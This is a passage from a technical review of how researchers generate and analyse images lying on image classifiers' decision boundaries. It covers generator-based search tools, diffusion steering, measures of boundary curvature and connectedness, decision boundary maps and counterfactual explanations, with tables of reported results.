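Another family of methods leaves the generator unchanged and searches among its codes. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that different layers of a generator control different kinds of features. StyleGAN, a GAN designed for control over such features, makes this easy to exploit. Its first network turns random numbers into an intermediate code w, which has a separate part for each layer of the generator. In StyleGAN2, the first three parts tend to control overall shape and perspective, the next four texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour. Replacing parts of a car's code with parts of a truck's can therefore give the car the truck's shape or colours, depending on which parts are replaced.

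Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, use this in a tool called Mimicry:

1. Generate an image of a chosen class from a code w₀. If the classifier gives it a different label, draw another code.
2. Take the classifier's second choice for this image as the target class, and generate a code w₁ for that class.
3. For every layer i, blend the two codes with a separate weight: wᵢ = κᵢw₀ᵢ + (1 − κᵢ)w₁ᵢ.
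4. Generate the image, read the classifier's confidences, and let an evolutionary algorithm adjust the weights κ. Repeat until the budget runs out.

There is one weight per layer instead of a single λ, so bisection cannot replace the evolutionary algorithm. The second choice is a sensible target because the classifier already gives it some confidence. If a 5 looks slightly like a 6 to the classifier, a tie between 5 and 6 should be easier to reach than one between 5 and 1. Mimicry lets the target change during the search if another class turns out to be closer.

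The algorithm tries to minimise the confidence balance

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ is the confidence in the original class and p₂ the confidence in the target. For the same gap, the value is lower when the two classes have more of the total. Confidences of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.11, while 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.33. But the value is zero for any exact tie, even if both confidences are 0.05 and a third class has 0.9, so someone still has to check for a third class afterwards. A second objective rewards weights that differ from those already tried. It pushed many of the weights towards 0 or 1, so that a layer came almost entirely from one of the two images. The results were often closer to a car's shape with a truck's texture than to an even blend of both.

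Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with two earlier tools, DeepJanus and Sinvad. DeepJanus represents a digit or a garment as a set of curves and moves their control points until two similar drawings get different labels. It doesn't work on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because no simple set of curves can represent such photographs. Sinvad (*SINVAD*, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that can also turn a real image into a code. Sinvad adds random noise to the code of a real image, recombines the best variants and makes smaller changes if progress stalls.

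All three tools could query a WideResNet-50 classifier up to 15,000 times for each image. They made ten images for each of ten classes in every dataset; for ImageNet, these were the first ten of its thousand classes. Closeness to the boundary was the Euclidean distance from the classifier's confidences to an even split, meaning 0.5 for two classes and 0 for the rest. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.14 from an even split, and complete certainty in either class is 0.71 from it. Mimicry's images were significantly closer than DeepJanus's on all three datasets that DeepJanus can handle, and significantly closer than Sinvad's on every dataset of the five except MNIST (p = 0.28).

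The table also gives the escape ratio, the share of images for which the starting class was no longer among the classifier's top two. These images are therefore not ties with that class. For the last three columns, about 20 online participants per dataset selected every class they recognised in ten images from each tool.

| Dataset | Tool | Escape ratio | Original class recognised | Target class recognised | Any class recognised |
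| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Mimicry | 0% | 46.0% | 42.2% | 96.5% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 1% | 36.0% | 26.8% | 79.0% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 2% | 69.0% | 9.0% | 83.0% |
| FashionMNIST | Mimicry | 0% | 41.7% | 28.0% | 94.4% |
| FashionMNIST | Sinvad | 5% | 27.2% | 21.0% | 75.7% |
| FashionMNIST | DeepJanus | 13% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 81.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Mimicry | 1% | 24.0% | 32.5% | 86.5% |
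| SVHN (house numbers) | Sinvad | 23% | 13.4% | 23.3% | 67.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | DeepJanus | 28% | 32.8% | 7.8% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0% | 47.0% | 8.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sinvad | 30% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 7% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 59% | 24.3% | 6.4% | 70.7% |

On MNIST, participants recognised the two classes about equally often in Mimicry's images, as one would hope for a realistic tie. On CIFAR-10, they recognised the original class five times as often as the target, although the classifier was nearly evenly split. On ImageNet, 71% recognised some class, but only 25% recognised the original or the target. At least 46% therefore recognised only other classes, which suggests that mixing the codes of two unlike objects often produces an image that resembles neither. Sinvad did slightly better here, probably because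 its images were blurred copies of real photographs in which the original object remained visible. Ten images per tool are too few for the smaller differences to mean much.

Mimicry does better than Sinvad on the harder datasets, but the comparison doesn't show which part of Mimicry is responsible. The tools search differently, and they also use different generators. Mimicry uses a StyleGAN, while Sinvad uses a VAE, which tends to produce blurry images. Sinvad also stops searching when its changes become too small, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet this rule ended the search as early as possible. Mimicry took much longer, at 79 seconds per image on MNIST and 413 on ImageNet, compared with 3 and 8 seconds for Sinvad. Running both searches on the same StyleGAN would isolate the effect of the search, because any remaining difference between the images could not come from the generator.

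### Truncation and bisection

A StyleGAN code far from the average can produce a malformed image. Truncation is a common remedy, which moves the code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the code stays where it is, and at ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average. Lower values of ψ usually make images more realistic but also more alike.

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) truncated the code of an image, mixed it with the code of a rival class, and used binary search to find the smallest mixing weight at which the label changed. A simpler version skips the mixing, lowers the truncation parameter ψ step by step from 1 to 0.5, and stops when the label changes.

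Both versions record a label change instead of an exact tie, so the recorded image is on the far side of the boundary and its two highest confidences may still be far apart. In the simpler version, ψ falls by up to 0.1 at a time, which can take the image well past the tie. Anyone who needs an equal-confidence image can bisect between the last two values of ψ, or continue the search over mixing weights until the confidences match.

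For each setting, Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 images with changed labels and asked people whether each was still a plausible member of its class. On MNIST, they accepted 11 of the 25 without truncation and 20 with ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, they accepted 13 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They accepted nearly all the Fashion-MNIST images in every setting. Truncation also made the accepted digits less varied, lowering the average perceptual difference between them from 0.194 to 0.152. An adaptive version, which lowered ψ only as far as each code required, needed 161 starting codes on MNIST instead of 504 and gave 15 accepted images.

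An image that passed this test looks like its original class to people, but the classifier gives it a different label. Merabishvili and colleagues were looking for such faults, so they also required the mixed image to be very similar to the one it came from. Their results show that using a generator doesn't guarantee that the image will have visible features of both classes. If a small change to the code is enough to change the label, the tied image will look much like the original.

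### Steering a diffusion model towards an even split

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, it sees images with different amounts of added noise and learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, steer this process with a classifier. If D(xₙ) is the image after the model's ordinary step from the noisier image xₙ, the steered step is

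xₙ₋₁ = D(xₙ) − γ∇L(xₙ).

The extra term moves the image in the direction that reduces the loss L, towards a tie between the two classes, and γ sets how far. The model's step moves the image towards what the model learned from real digits.

For the loss, Wei and colleagues use the cross-entropy between the classifier's confidences and a target of one half for each of two classes, such as 3 and 7. Written out for classes s and t, it is the loss introduced earlier for searches that start from noise:

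L = −½ log pₛ − ½ log pₜ = −½ log(pₛpₜ).

The loss is smallest at an even split because pₛ and pₜ add up to at most 1, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Their product is therefore at most ¼, so the smallest possible loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

A few values show what the loss rewards:

| Confidence in s | Confidence in t | All other classes | Loss |
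| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.714 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.204 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.204 |

The loss is the same for an exact tie that leaves 0.4 for other classes as for a split of 0.9 to 0.1. By contrast, the uniform target in the Boundary Conditional GAN rewards spreading confidence over all ten digits.

The derivative of L is pₛ − ½ for the logit of s, pₜ − ½ for the logit of t, and pₖ for the logit of any other class k. If the classifier is 99% sure that an image is a 3, the derivative for the 7 is about −0.49, so the correction strongly raises the 7's logit. The search therefore doesn't stall at confident images the way it does with the squared error used in early network inversion. The correction weakens near the tie. At 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is only 0.02 above its minimum, and the diffusion model's own step can easily keep the image there.

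Wei and colleagues therefore kept only images whose top two confidences were both above 0.4. As with GASTeN, these images are near the boundary instead of exact ties. The search used γ = 0.1 and 50 denoising steps, with a small diffusion model trained on MNIST. Earlier searches without a diffusion model often produced images that people could not recognise and labelled almost at random.

The diffusion model sometimes produced shapes that were not digits, so Wei and colleagues added a further check for realism. In a preliminary experiment, 276 people judged whether nearly 20,000 generated images were digits, and the researchers trained a network to predict how many would say yes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human judgements. They added this network's score to the loss and discarded images that scored below 0.5. The remaining images were suitable for trials in which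 people named the digits, but human judgement had helped to determine what they look like, and images on the boundary resemble digits partly because the search discarded those that didn't.

Wei and colleagues used the same diffusion model with five classifiers, from logistic regression to a vision transformer, which makes it possible to compare the classifiers' ties with the generator held fixed. They also steered the model towards images that one classifier labels a 3 and another labels a 7, each with a confidence of at least 0.9. Such an image is far from a tie for either classifier, but it lies between their boundaries. These images show that the boundaries differ even among images this generator can make, so the generator alone doesn't determine where a boundary lies.

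### What the generator leaves out

All these methods search only among images the generator can produce, and the generator has usually been trained on the same data as the classifier. This was true of Mimicry's StyleGANs and of the digit models in the diffusion study. Suppose the training photographs contain no dogs in snow, and the classifier is evenly split between cat and dog on many pictures of dogs in snow. A generator trained on the same photographs would be unlikely to produce any of these pictures, so the search would miss ties where the classifier is probably least reliable.

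A realistic tie is also not necessarily ambiguous. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class could be correct, whatever any particular classifier outputs. They examined the 300 MNIST test images on which a standard classifier was most uncertain and considered only 18 possibly ambiguous. Some of the others barely resembled digits, and some were clear digits that were hard for the classifier. An image on the boundary can likewise be ambiguous, malformed or clear. If it is clear, the boundary is in the wrong place, and some nearby images are misclassified.

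AmbiGuess, Weiss and colleagues' own generator, doesn't use the classifier under test. It searches the latent space of an autoencoder for images between two classes and gives each image a probability for both labels. They built it to test tools that detect unreliable predictions, but it can also be a control for boundary searches. If a classifier is confident on most AmbiGuess images between 4 and 9, while GASTeN finds evenly split images that look just as ambiguous, their ambiguous look probably comes more from the generator than from the classifier. If the classifier is unsure about both sets, its boundary seems to pass through the ambiguous digits. Weiss and colleagues found that simple measures based on softmax confidence were good at detecting their ambiguous images, which suggests that such images usually lie near the boundary.

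Other controls test the objection more directly, and the simplest is to compare the ties with images from the same generator without the classifier's influence. If half of the 7s generated that way have a short top bar, a short bar in the ties is no evidence about the classifier. Teixeira and colleagues compared image quality in this way. The FID rose from 3.2 to 17.7 for digits when they added the 50 classifiers to the training, but only from 17.3 to 18.6 for chest X-rays. Comparing the same two sets of images could also show which features became more common.

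Repeating the search with a different type of generator, trained on different data, tests whether a feature of the evenly split images depends on the generator. A feature that appears with both generators is more likely to come from the classifier. The second generator can also reveal parts of the boundary that the first search missed, which changing the classifier cannot do.

A search over pixels from the same starting image can find what a search through the generator misses. In the cat-and-dog example, it would show that the classifier depends heavily on v. One can also take real images on which the classifier is nearly tied and look for codes that reproduce them. If no code reproduces an image, the generator doesn't cover that part of the boundary. This second check works only for images already collected, so it would miss dogs in snow if the test set had none either.

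## The shape of the boundary

Each equal-confidence image is a point on the classifier's decision boundary, and a collection of them can show whether the boundary is flat, how often it folds, and whether each class occupies one connected region or many scattered ones. The linear distance estimate and Brau and colleagues' error bound both rely on the boundary being nearly flat close to an image, so the boundary's shape also affects how reliable they are.

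### Lines between two ties

Suppose a two-class network has a linear logit difference g, so that its boundary is flat, and that x₁ and x₂ are two ties. Every point on the line between them then satisfies

g((1 − λ)x₁ + λx₂) = (1 − λ)g(x₁) + λg(x₂) = 0,

so it is also a tie. This gives a simple test: if the confidence leaves one half anywhere on the line, the boundary is not flat.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary plotted their ship-plane network's confidences along four such lines. The confidences didn't stay at one half along any of them. One line lay entirely on one side of the boundary, as it would if the boundary curved steadily like a bowl. The other three behaved in more complicated ways. These results show that the boundary isn't flat, but four lines are too few to show how strongly it bends in general.

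The confidences can also exaggerate how much the boundary bends. If the boundary is a circle of radius 10 and two ties are 4 units apart, the midpoint between them is only 0.2 units from the circle. The confidence there is 0.55 if g changes by 1 per unit of distance, but 0.98 if g changes by 20 per unit, although the boundary has the same shape. The distance from the midpoint to the boundary would be a better measure, but it also depends on how far apart the two ties are. Halving their separation makes that distance about four times smaller.

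The uneven change in confidence between an image and its closest flip point doesn't show that the boundary is far from linear, although Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also cite it as evidence. If g = u³, the confidence changes very unevenly with u, but the boundary is the flat surface u = 0. Only the lines between two ties test the shape of the boundary.

### Counting label changes

In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang turn the line test into a score. They take two of DeepDIG's borderline images, blend them in m proportions, and count how many times the label changes from one blend to the next. The number of changes divided by m is the oscillation of that line. Input-space decision boundary complexity (IDC) is the average oscillation over many lines.

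Suppose ten blends between two ties have the labels cat, cat, cat, dog, dog, dog, dog, cat, cat, cat. The label changes twice, so the oscillation is 2/10 = 0.2. With 100 blends on the same line and still two changes, it would be 0.02. Karimi, Derr and Tang don't state m, so their scores can be compared with each other but not converted into a number of crossings.

IDC measures how much the boundary folds, not how much it curves. If the boundary is a smooth bowl, a straight line between two ties stays on one side of it, so the label hardly ever changes along the line and IDC is about as low as for a flat boundary.

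The other two measures use the features that the network's last layer receives. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier with a flat boundary, learns to separate the two classes using the features of the training images. EDC1 is the average distance of a set of images from the SVM's boundary, scaled between 0 and 1. EDC2 is the SVM's accuracy on those images, with each borderline image labelled as the class from which DeepDIG's search started. The table shows the results for one pair of classes per dataset: the digits 1 and 2, trousers and pullovers, and automobiles and birds.

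| Network | IDC | EDC1, test images | EDC1, ties | EDC2, test images | EDC2, ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.037 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 99.2% | 39.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.018 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 99.7% | 58.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.035 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 99.4% | 37.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.017 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 99.5% | 52.8% |
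| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 0.038 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 99.7% | 38.5% |

The convolutional networks had about twice the IDC of the fully connected ones on the same data. Size doesn't explain this, because the fully connected networks had three times as many parameters. Karimi, Derr and Tang suggest that GoogLeNet's boundary is more complex than the ResNet's partly because GoogLeNet has too many parameters, but they count 6.2 million in GoogLeNet and 21.3 million in the ResNet. The difference between the two networks' scores, 0.038 and 0.035, may be due to chance, since each score comes from a single trained network.

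The paper contradicts itself about EDC2. It says that a more complicated boundary gives a higher accuracy on ties when it defines the measure, but a lower accuracy when it discusses the results. The second version is the plausible one, because a linear classifier should do worse when the classes are harder to separate with a flat surface. It also fits the table, where the correlation between IDC and EDC2 on ties is about −0.86. However, the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two fully connected networks and the other four.

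A deeper problem with EDC2 is that it isn't clear why it should measure complexity. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the boundary between the two classes is flat in feature space for every network in the table. DeepDIG's ties lie almost exactly on that boundary. If the SVM had learned the same flat surface, tiny differences between the two confidences would decide which side each tie fell on, and its accuracy would probably be close to 50%. An accuracy of 37% or 83% suggests that the SVM's surface is slightly shifted or tilted relative to the network's.

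Guan and Loew also start from ties, but measure how they spread. They find ties between one image and a group of similar images from the other class, then use principal component analysis to find what share of the ties' variation lies in each direction. Their score is the entropy of these shares, scaled so that it is 0 if the ties lie on a line and 1 if they spread equally in all directions. For three cat-and-dog networks with test accuracies of 73%, 63% and 58%, the average scores were 0.850, 0.877 and 0.887, so the more accurate networks had lower scores.

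They interpret a lower score as a sign of a simpler boundary, but caution that a complex boundary can also have a low score. A simple boundary can also have a high one. In three dimensions, ties spread evenly over a flat plane score 0.63, while ties along a straight line score 0, although both sets fit a flat boundary. The score therefore depends on how the training images are arranged as well as on the boundary. Simpler boundaries don't always go with higher accuracy either. In the DeepDIG study, the convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were slightly more accurate than the fully connected ones, despite their higher IDC.

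### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Curvature measures bending at a single point. Take a direction v of length 1 along the surface, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of g. The curvature in that direction has the size

|vᵀHv| / ‖∇g‖,

which is 1/R for a sphere of radius R and zero for a flat surface. A boundary among CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 directions at each point, and it can be flat in some and sharply bent in others.

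Fawzi and colleagues measured all of these curvatures in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. For two small networks, LeNet and NiN, they found the tie nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At these ties, the boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and noticeably curved in a few.

The curved directions were largely the same from one image to the next. Fawzi and colleagues collected the 200 most important ones from 100 training images, and the boundary was also unusually curved in these directions near images they had not used. They then measured what fraction of the length of various changes to an image lay within these 200 directions:

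| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial change | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The figure for random noise is the value expected by chance, since the square root of 200/3,072 is 0.26. Adversarial changes have a large component along the curved directions, while a step from one photograph to another has very little. A boundary can therefore look nearly flat along lines between photographs and still bend sharply where an attack crosses it.

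Most of the noticeable curvatures had the same sign. The average curvature was negative when seen from an ordinary image and positive when seen from an adversarial copy. This change of sign is expected, because a surface that bulges towards one side is hollow from the other. The sign alone is easy to misread, but He and colleagues found that most random steps from a point just across the boundary lead back to the correct class, which suggests that the region of wrong labels bulges towards the ordinary image.

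Paiton and colleagues confirmed some of this on a much larger network, a ResNet-50. Every boundary point they measured had curvatures of both signs, and the average was usually negative after normal training. The boundary was more sharply curved in directions found by an attack than in random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary both between test images and near adversarial examples, though less so in random directions. The training method affected curvature and distance to the boundary much more than architecture or test accuracy did.

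Adversarial training also changed which classes were close to an image. In the 50 directions where the boundary was nearest, adversarially trained networks usually had a greater variety of classes on the other side, and these classes were more evenly represented for every category except bird and ship.

### Whether each class has a single region

A region is connected if one can move between any two of its points without leaving it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested whether the region a network labels "ship" is connected by drawing a straight line between every pair of correctly classified test images of ships. On 89% of the lines, the network assigned the label "ship" at every point. Each image had such lines to at least 220 others, and a path of one or more such lines joined every pair.

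They conclude that the ship region is star-shaped, but their paths, which are made of several straight lines, show only that the ships are connected. A region is star-shaped if it has a centre from which a straight line to every other point stays inside. A zigzag corridor is connected, because one can walk from one end to the other, but it isn't star-shaped if no point in it can be joined to both ends by straight lines that stay inside.

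The figure of 220 doesn't help either, because it is for the least connected ship. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test ships, so if the network did about as well on ships as it did overall, it classified about 840 of them correctly, and the least connected ship had direct lines to about a quarter of those. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give no figure for the most connected ship, which is the one that matters. If it had direct lines to all the others, it would be a possible centre, though the centre could also be an image that isn't in the test set.

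They wanted to show that linear approximations to the boundary are inadequate, and they don't need a star to do that. If the boundary between two classes is flat, the line between any two members of a class stays inside that class's region, so the 11% of lines that left the ship region are enough to rule out a flat boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues had earlier looked for paths on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. Their method starts with the straight line between two images that have the same label. If part of the line has another label, it takes the midpoint, moves it into the right region by the smallest change it can find if necessary, and repeats the procedure on both halves. They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

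- two ordinary images with the same label
- an ordinary image and an adversarial copy of an image from another class
- an ordinary image and random noise that they had altered until it received the same label

The method found a nearly straight path for every pair. The adversarial pairs are the most informative, because their paths suggest that the narrow region of wrong labels around a bare crossing is usually a thin extension of the main dog region, not a separate patch among the cats. But Fawzi and colleagues checked the labels only at sample points, so a path could have crossed another region between two of those points.

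A connected region can still have a hole, like a ring. A loop drawn around the hole can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring, while in a region without such holes, which mathematicians call simply connected, every loop can. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested this with loops made of four images of one predicted class and the paths between them:

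1. Stretch a surface across the loop by blending the four images, and check the labels at points on a grid.
2. If some labels are wrong, divide the surface into four patches.
3. Move any new corner with a wrong label back into the region, but leave the loop itself unchanged.
4. Repeat until every patch either passes the label check or has four correctly labelled corners that differ by at most half a brightness level.

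Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet networks, although 61 needed substitute images or another run. Each loop contains four paths of the kind Fawzi and colleagues used, so the result also extends the evidence for connected regions to newer network designs. For ConvNeXt and two vision transformers, 28% to 42% of the first surfaces needed no division, compared with 7% to 16% for three older convolutional networks. Each network had its own set of images, and Swaminathan and Akgün don't attribute the difference to the architecture.

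Swaminathan and Akgün also tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly left loops around the hole unfilled, as long as the hole was no smaller than the resolution. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for untrained ones. The untrained networks gave almost every image the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün first shifted these networks' logits to make more classes appear. Training was therefore not the only difference between the two groups.

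Even a perfect version of this test would miss some holes. In three-dimensional space, for example, a loop can slip around a ball-shaped hole and shrink to a point. The test could likewise miss a pocket of another class inside the cat region, although the search for paths might reveal that the pocket is separate from the rest of its class.

### Planes and maps

Pictures of decision boundaries usually show a plane through three images a, b and c, which contains every image of the form

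a + α(b − a) + β(c − a).

Distances within such a plane are accurate if the axes have the right scale, but a plane shows very little of the space around it. A U-shaped region looks like two separate islands if only its two arms cross the plane, so separate islands aren't evidence that the regions are disconnected in the full space. Counting them can still be useful. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) counts connected regions within low-dimensional slices and reports that the count correlates with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data.

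A plane can also make an image look much farther from the boundary than it is. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, a cat image appears to be 10 units from the boundary on a plane where v is zero, but there is a tie about 0.01 units away, outside that plane.

Decision boundary maps distort more, because they show a whole dataset at once. *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps* (Machado, Behrisch and Telea, 2024) describes how to make one. A projection method first arranges the images as points in two dimensions. A second network learns to turn any position on this map back into an image. The classifier then labels the image for each pixel of the map, and the pixel takes the colour of that class.

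The images on such a map form a curved sheet in the space of all images, and the map flattens that sheet. Moving one pixel on the map may barely change the image in one place and change it a lot in another. Some of the images may also be far from any training image.

Machado and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate each map pixel's distance to the boundary in image space. On a map of MNIST digits, the estimated distances varied widely within the coloured zones, and some whole areas far from any visible border were close to the boundary. The interiors of the zones had seemed safe because the classifier was highly confident almost everywhere except in thin bands between them. When Machado and colleagues gave wrong labels to ten images from one of the areas close to the boundary and added them to the 5,000 training images, the retrained classifier's zones changed visibly.

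Another way to map a boundary is to mark where the network's output is most sensitive to small changes in the image. Panahi and colleagues examined when this works. Their measure, the finite-time maximum Lyapunov exponent, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the network magnifies a tiny change in its input, divided by the number of layers. They assume that the data form the same Gaussian clouds as in their idealised two-class case, with all centres equally far apart, and that the network has learned the correct probabilities exactly.

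The method works with two classes because the confidence changes fastest at a tie, but it can fail with three. If cat and dog are tied at a confidence above about 0.379 each, sensitivity is highest on the boundary between them. If they are tied between one third and 0.379, fox is nearly tied with them, and sensitivity is lowest on the boundary. At 0.35, for example, a small step off the cat–dog boundary in either direction makes the output more sensitive.

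The result also depends on the output measured and how the network was trained. For two classes, training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gives a logit difference that is equally sensitive everywhere. Training a single output to match targets of −1 and 1 by squared error makes that output most sensitive at the boundary. Both networks have the same flat boundary, so its shape can't be inferred from sensitivity. Small networks trained on two-dimensional data matched these predictions closely, but Panahi and colleagues did not test photographs. Their three-class case still shows that a band of high sensitivity doesn't always mark a boundary, and that a boundary can lie where sensitivity is low.

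### Agreement between trained networks

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order, so training the same design twice gives two different networks. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) points out that two networks with similar test accuracy may not compute the same function. If both are right on 95% of images, for example, they can disagree on as many as 10%. The paper proposes comparing the distributions of the networks' logit gaps over a set of images. This comparison is more informative than accuracy, but it can't show whether two boundaries coincide, because two networks can have the same distribution of gaps and be nearly tied on different images.

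Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared the boundaries more directly in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, using planes through three images. They found that separate training runs of the same architecture produced very similar regions, especially in wide networks, while changing the architecture visibly changed the boundary. The exception was networks only just large enough to fit their training data, whose regions broke up into many small fragments that changed from run to run.

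Two networks can agree over most of a plane without sharing any ties. Suppose their boundaries are straight lines across a square 20 units wide, both parallel to one side and 1 unit apart. The networks agree on 95% of the square but have no ties in common. An image on which one network is evenly split may therefore get a confident label from a network trained the same way in another run. A feature that appears in the ties of several separately trained networks is more likely to come from the data or the architecture than from randomness in a single run.

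## What boundary images show about learned categories

Ties can also help show which features a classifier has learned to associate with each class. Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, the cat logit is 8 above the dog logit. If someone rounds off the cat's pointed ears, changes nothing else, and the two logits become equal, the classifier must be using the shape of the ears, at least in this photograph.

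Researchers call an altered image like this a visual counterfactual explanation, though they usually alter it slightly past the tie so that the label changes. *FiRe* (2026) contrasts these images with saliency maps, which mark the regions connected with a prediction but don't show what would have to be different in those regions to change it.

If rounding a cat's ears changes the logit difference at all, the ears matter to the classifier. If the edit produces a tie between cat and dog, it also shows that rounding the ears is enough to offset all the other evidence for a cat. An edit that goes far into the dog region may include changes that the new label didn't require, so *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends counterfactuals close to the boundary.

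The inference applies only to the edited image. Suppose a classifier labels an animal "dog" only if it has both floppy ears and a collar. Removing the collar changes the label for a floppy-eared animal but not for a cat with pointed ears.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that even a realistic edit can mislead, because a search among realistic images can still exploit small irregularities in the classifier that do not reflect how it responds to larger changes. To reduce this risk, they train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow the copy's gradients until the original classifier's label changes.

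They also make several counterfactuals for an image and stop each new one from repeating an earlier change. In one of their examples, a classifier stops labeling a person blond if the hair gets darker or if the person gains a beard. Someone who saw only the darker hair would wrongly conclude that the classifier's category matches the everyday meaning of "blond".

### Images of a single class

An image that maximises the logit of one class, as in feature visualisation, answers a different question. Let F measure how much fur is visible and E how pointed the ears are, with negative values for floppy ears. Suppose the logits are

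z_cat = 3F + 2E and z_dog = 3F − 2E.

An image that maximises the cat logit has a lot of fur (F) and very pointed ears (E). Fur raises the dog logit equally, so the difference between the two logits is 4E. A search for the nearest tie, starting from a cat with F = 2 and E = 2, reduces E to zero and leaves F unchanged. This shows that the classifier separates cats from dogs by their ears alone, which the maximised image doesn't show.

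Tagade and Rumbelow tested whether images of a single class can predict a classifier's mistakes. The image that ResNet-18 produced for "academic gown" included a prominent light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. Its accuracy was 60% for darker-skinned people and 72.5% for lighter-skinned people. With 50 photographs in each group, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

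They also predicted that the network would confuse a mortarboard, the flat graduation cap, with an academic gown when a face was present, because the image for "mortarboard" showed a much fainter face than the one for "academic gown". On real photographs of mortarboards, accuracy was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average confidence in "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

Comparing two maximised images can suggest what separates two classes, but the researcher has to guess which of their many differences matters. The researcher could test directly whether a face matters by adding one to a photograph of a mortarboard and measuring the logit difference, because the rest of the photograph would stay the same.

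### Grouping borderline images

Two classes can tie in many ways, and Gomes and colleagues looked for patterns among them. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate images near the classifier's boundary with GASTeN, and keep those with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Take each image's features from the classifier's last hidden layer and compress them to between 10 and 60 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. Then divide the images into groups by fitting a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds.
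3. From each group, pick the medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others in the group.
4. Make attribution maps of the chosen images with a method called GradientSHAP.

The experiments used three pairs of MNIST digits (7 and 1, 8 and 0, 5 and 3) and two pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes (dress and top, sneaker and sandal). Each pair was tested on three small convolutional networks with different numbers of filters. Accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 98.9%.

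The method allowed between 3 and 15 groups, and the number it produced tended to be near one end of this range or the other, without a clear pattern. This gives little reason to think that the ambiguous images at each boundary divide naturally into a particular number of kinds. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart, was between 0.26 and 0.52. Gomes and colleagues call this quality modest. They also tuned the settings to maximise this score, so it may overstate the quality of the groups.

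Gomes and colleagues show the chosen images for only the one of the 15 combinations with the best silhouette score, a four-filter network that separates 7s from 1s. The images differed mainly in how far the digit was rotated, and all lacked part of the 7's top bar. In the attribution maps, the 7's upper corner and the middle of its stroke counted towards 7, while pixels in the centre of the image counted towards 1. They conclude that the network has difficulty learning the missing part of the bar.

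This conclusion rests on the researchers' own inspection of the images and maps, which they did not ask other people to interpret. They leave quantitative tests of the chosen images to future work. GASTeN may also produce many 7s with a short bar regardless of the classifier. A more direct test would be to restore the bar to full length in the borderline images and see whether confidence in 7 rises, then shorten it in ordinary 7s and see whether confidence falls.

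The grouping can't show what separates the two classes. All the images that Gomes and colleagues kept have logit differences close to zero, so if the network's last layer is a weighted sum of the features, as is usual, the differences between the groups must nearly cancel in that sum. Rotation distinguishes one group from another, but it may not affect the choice between 7 and 1, or something else in the image may offset its effect. The short bar is a better candidate for what separates the classes because all the chosen images share it.

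### Editing named features

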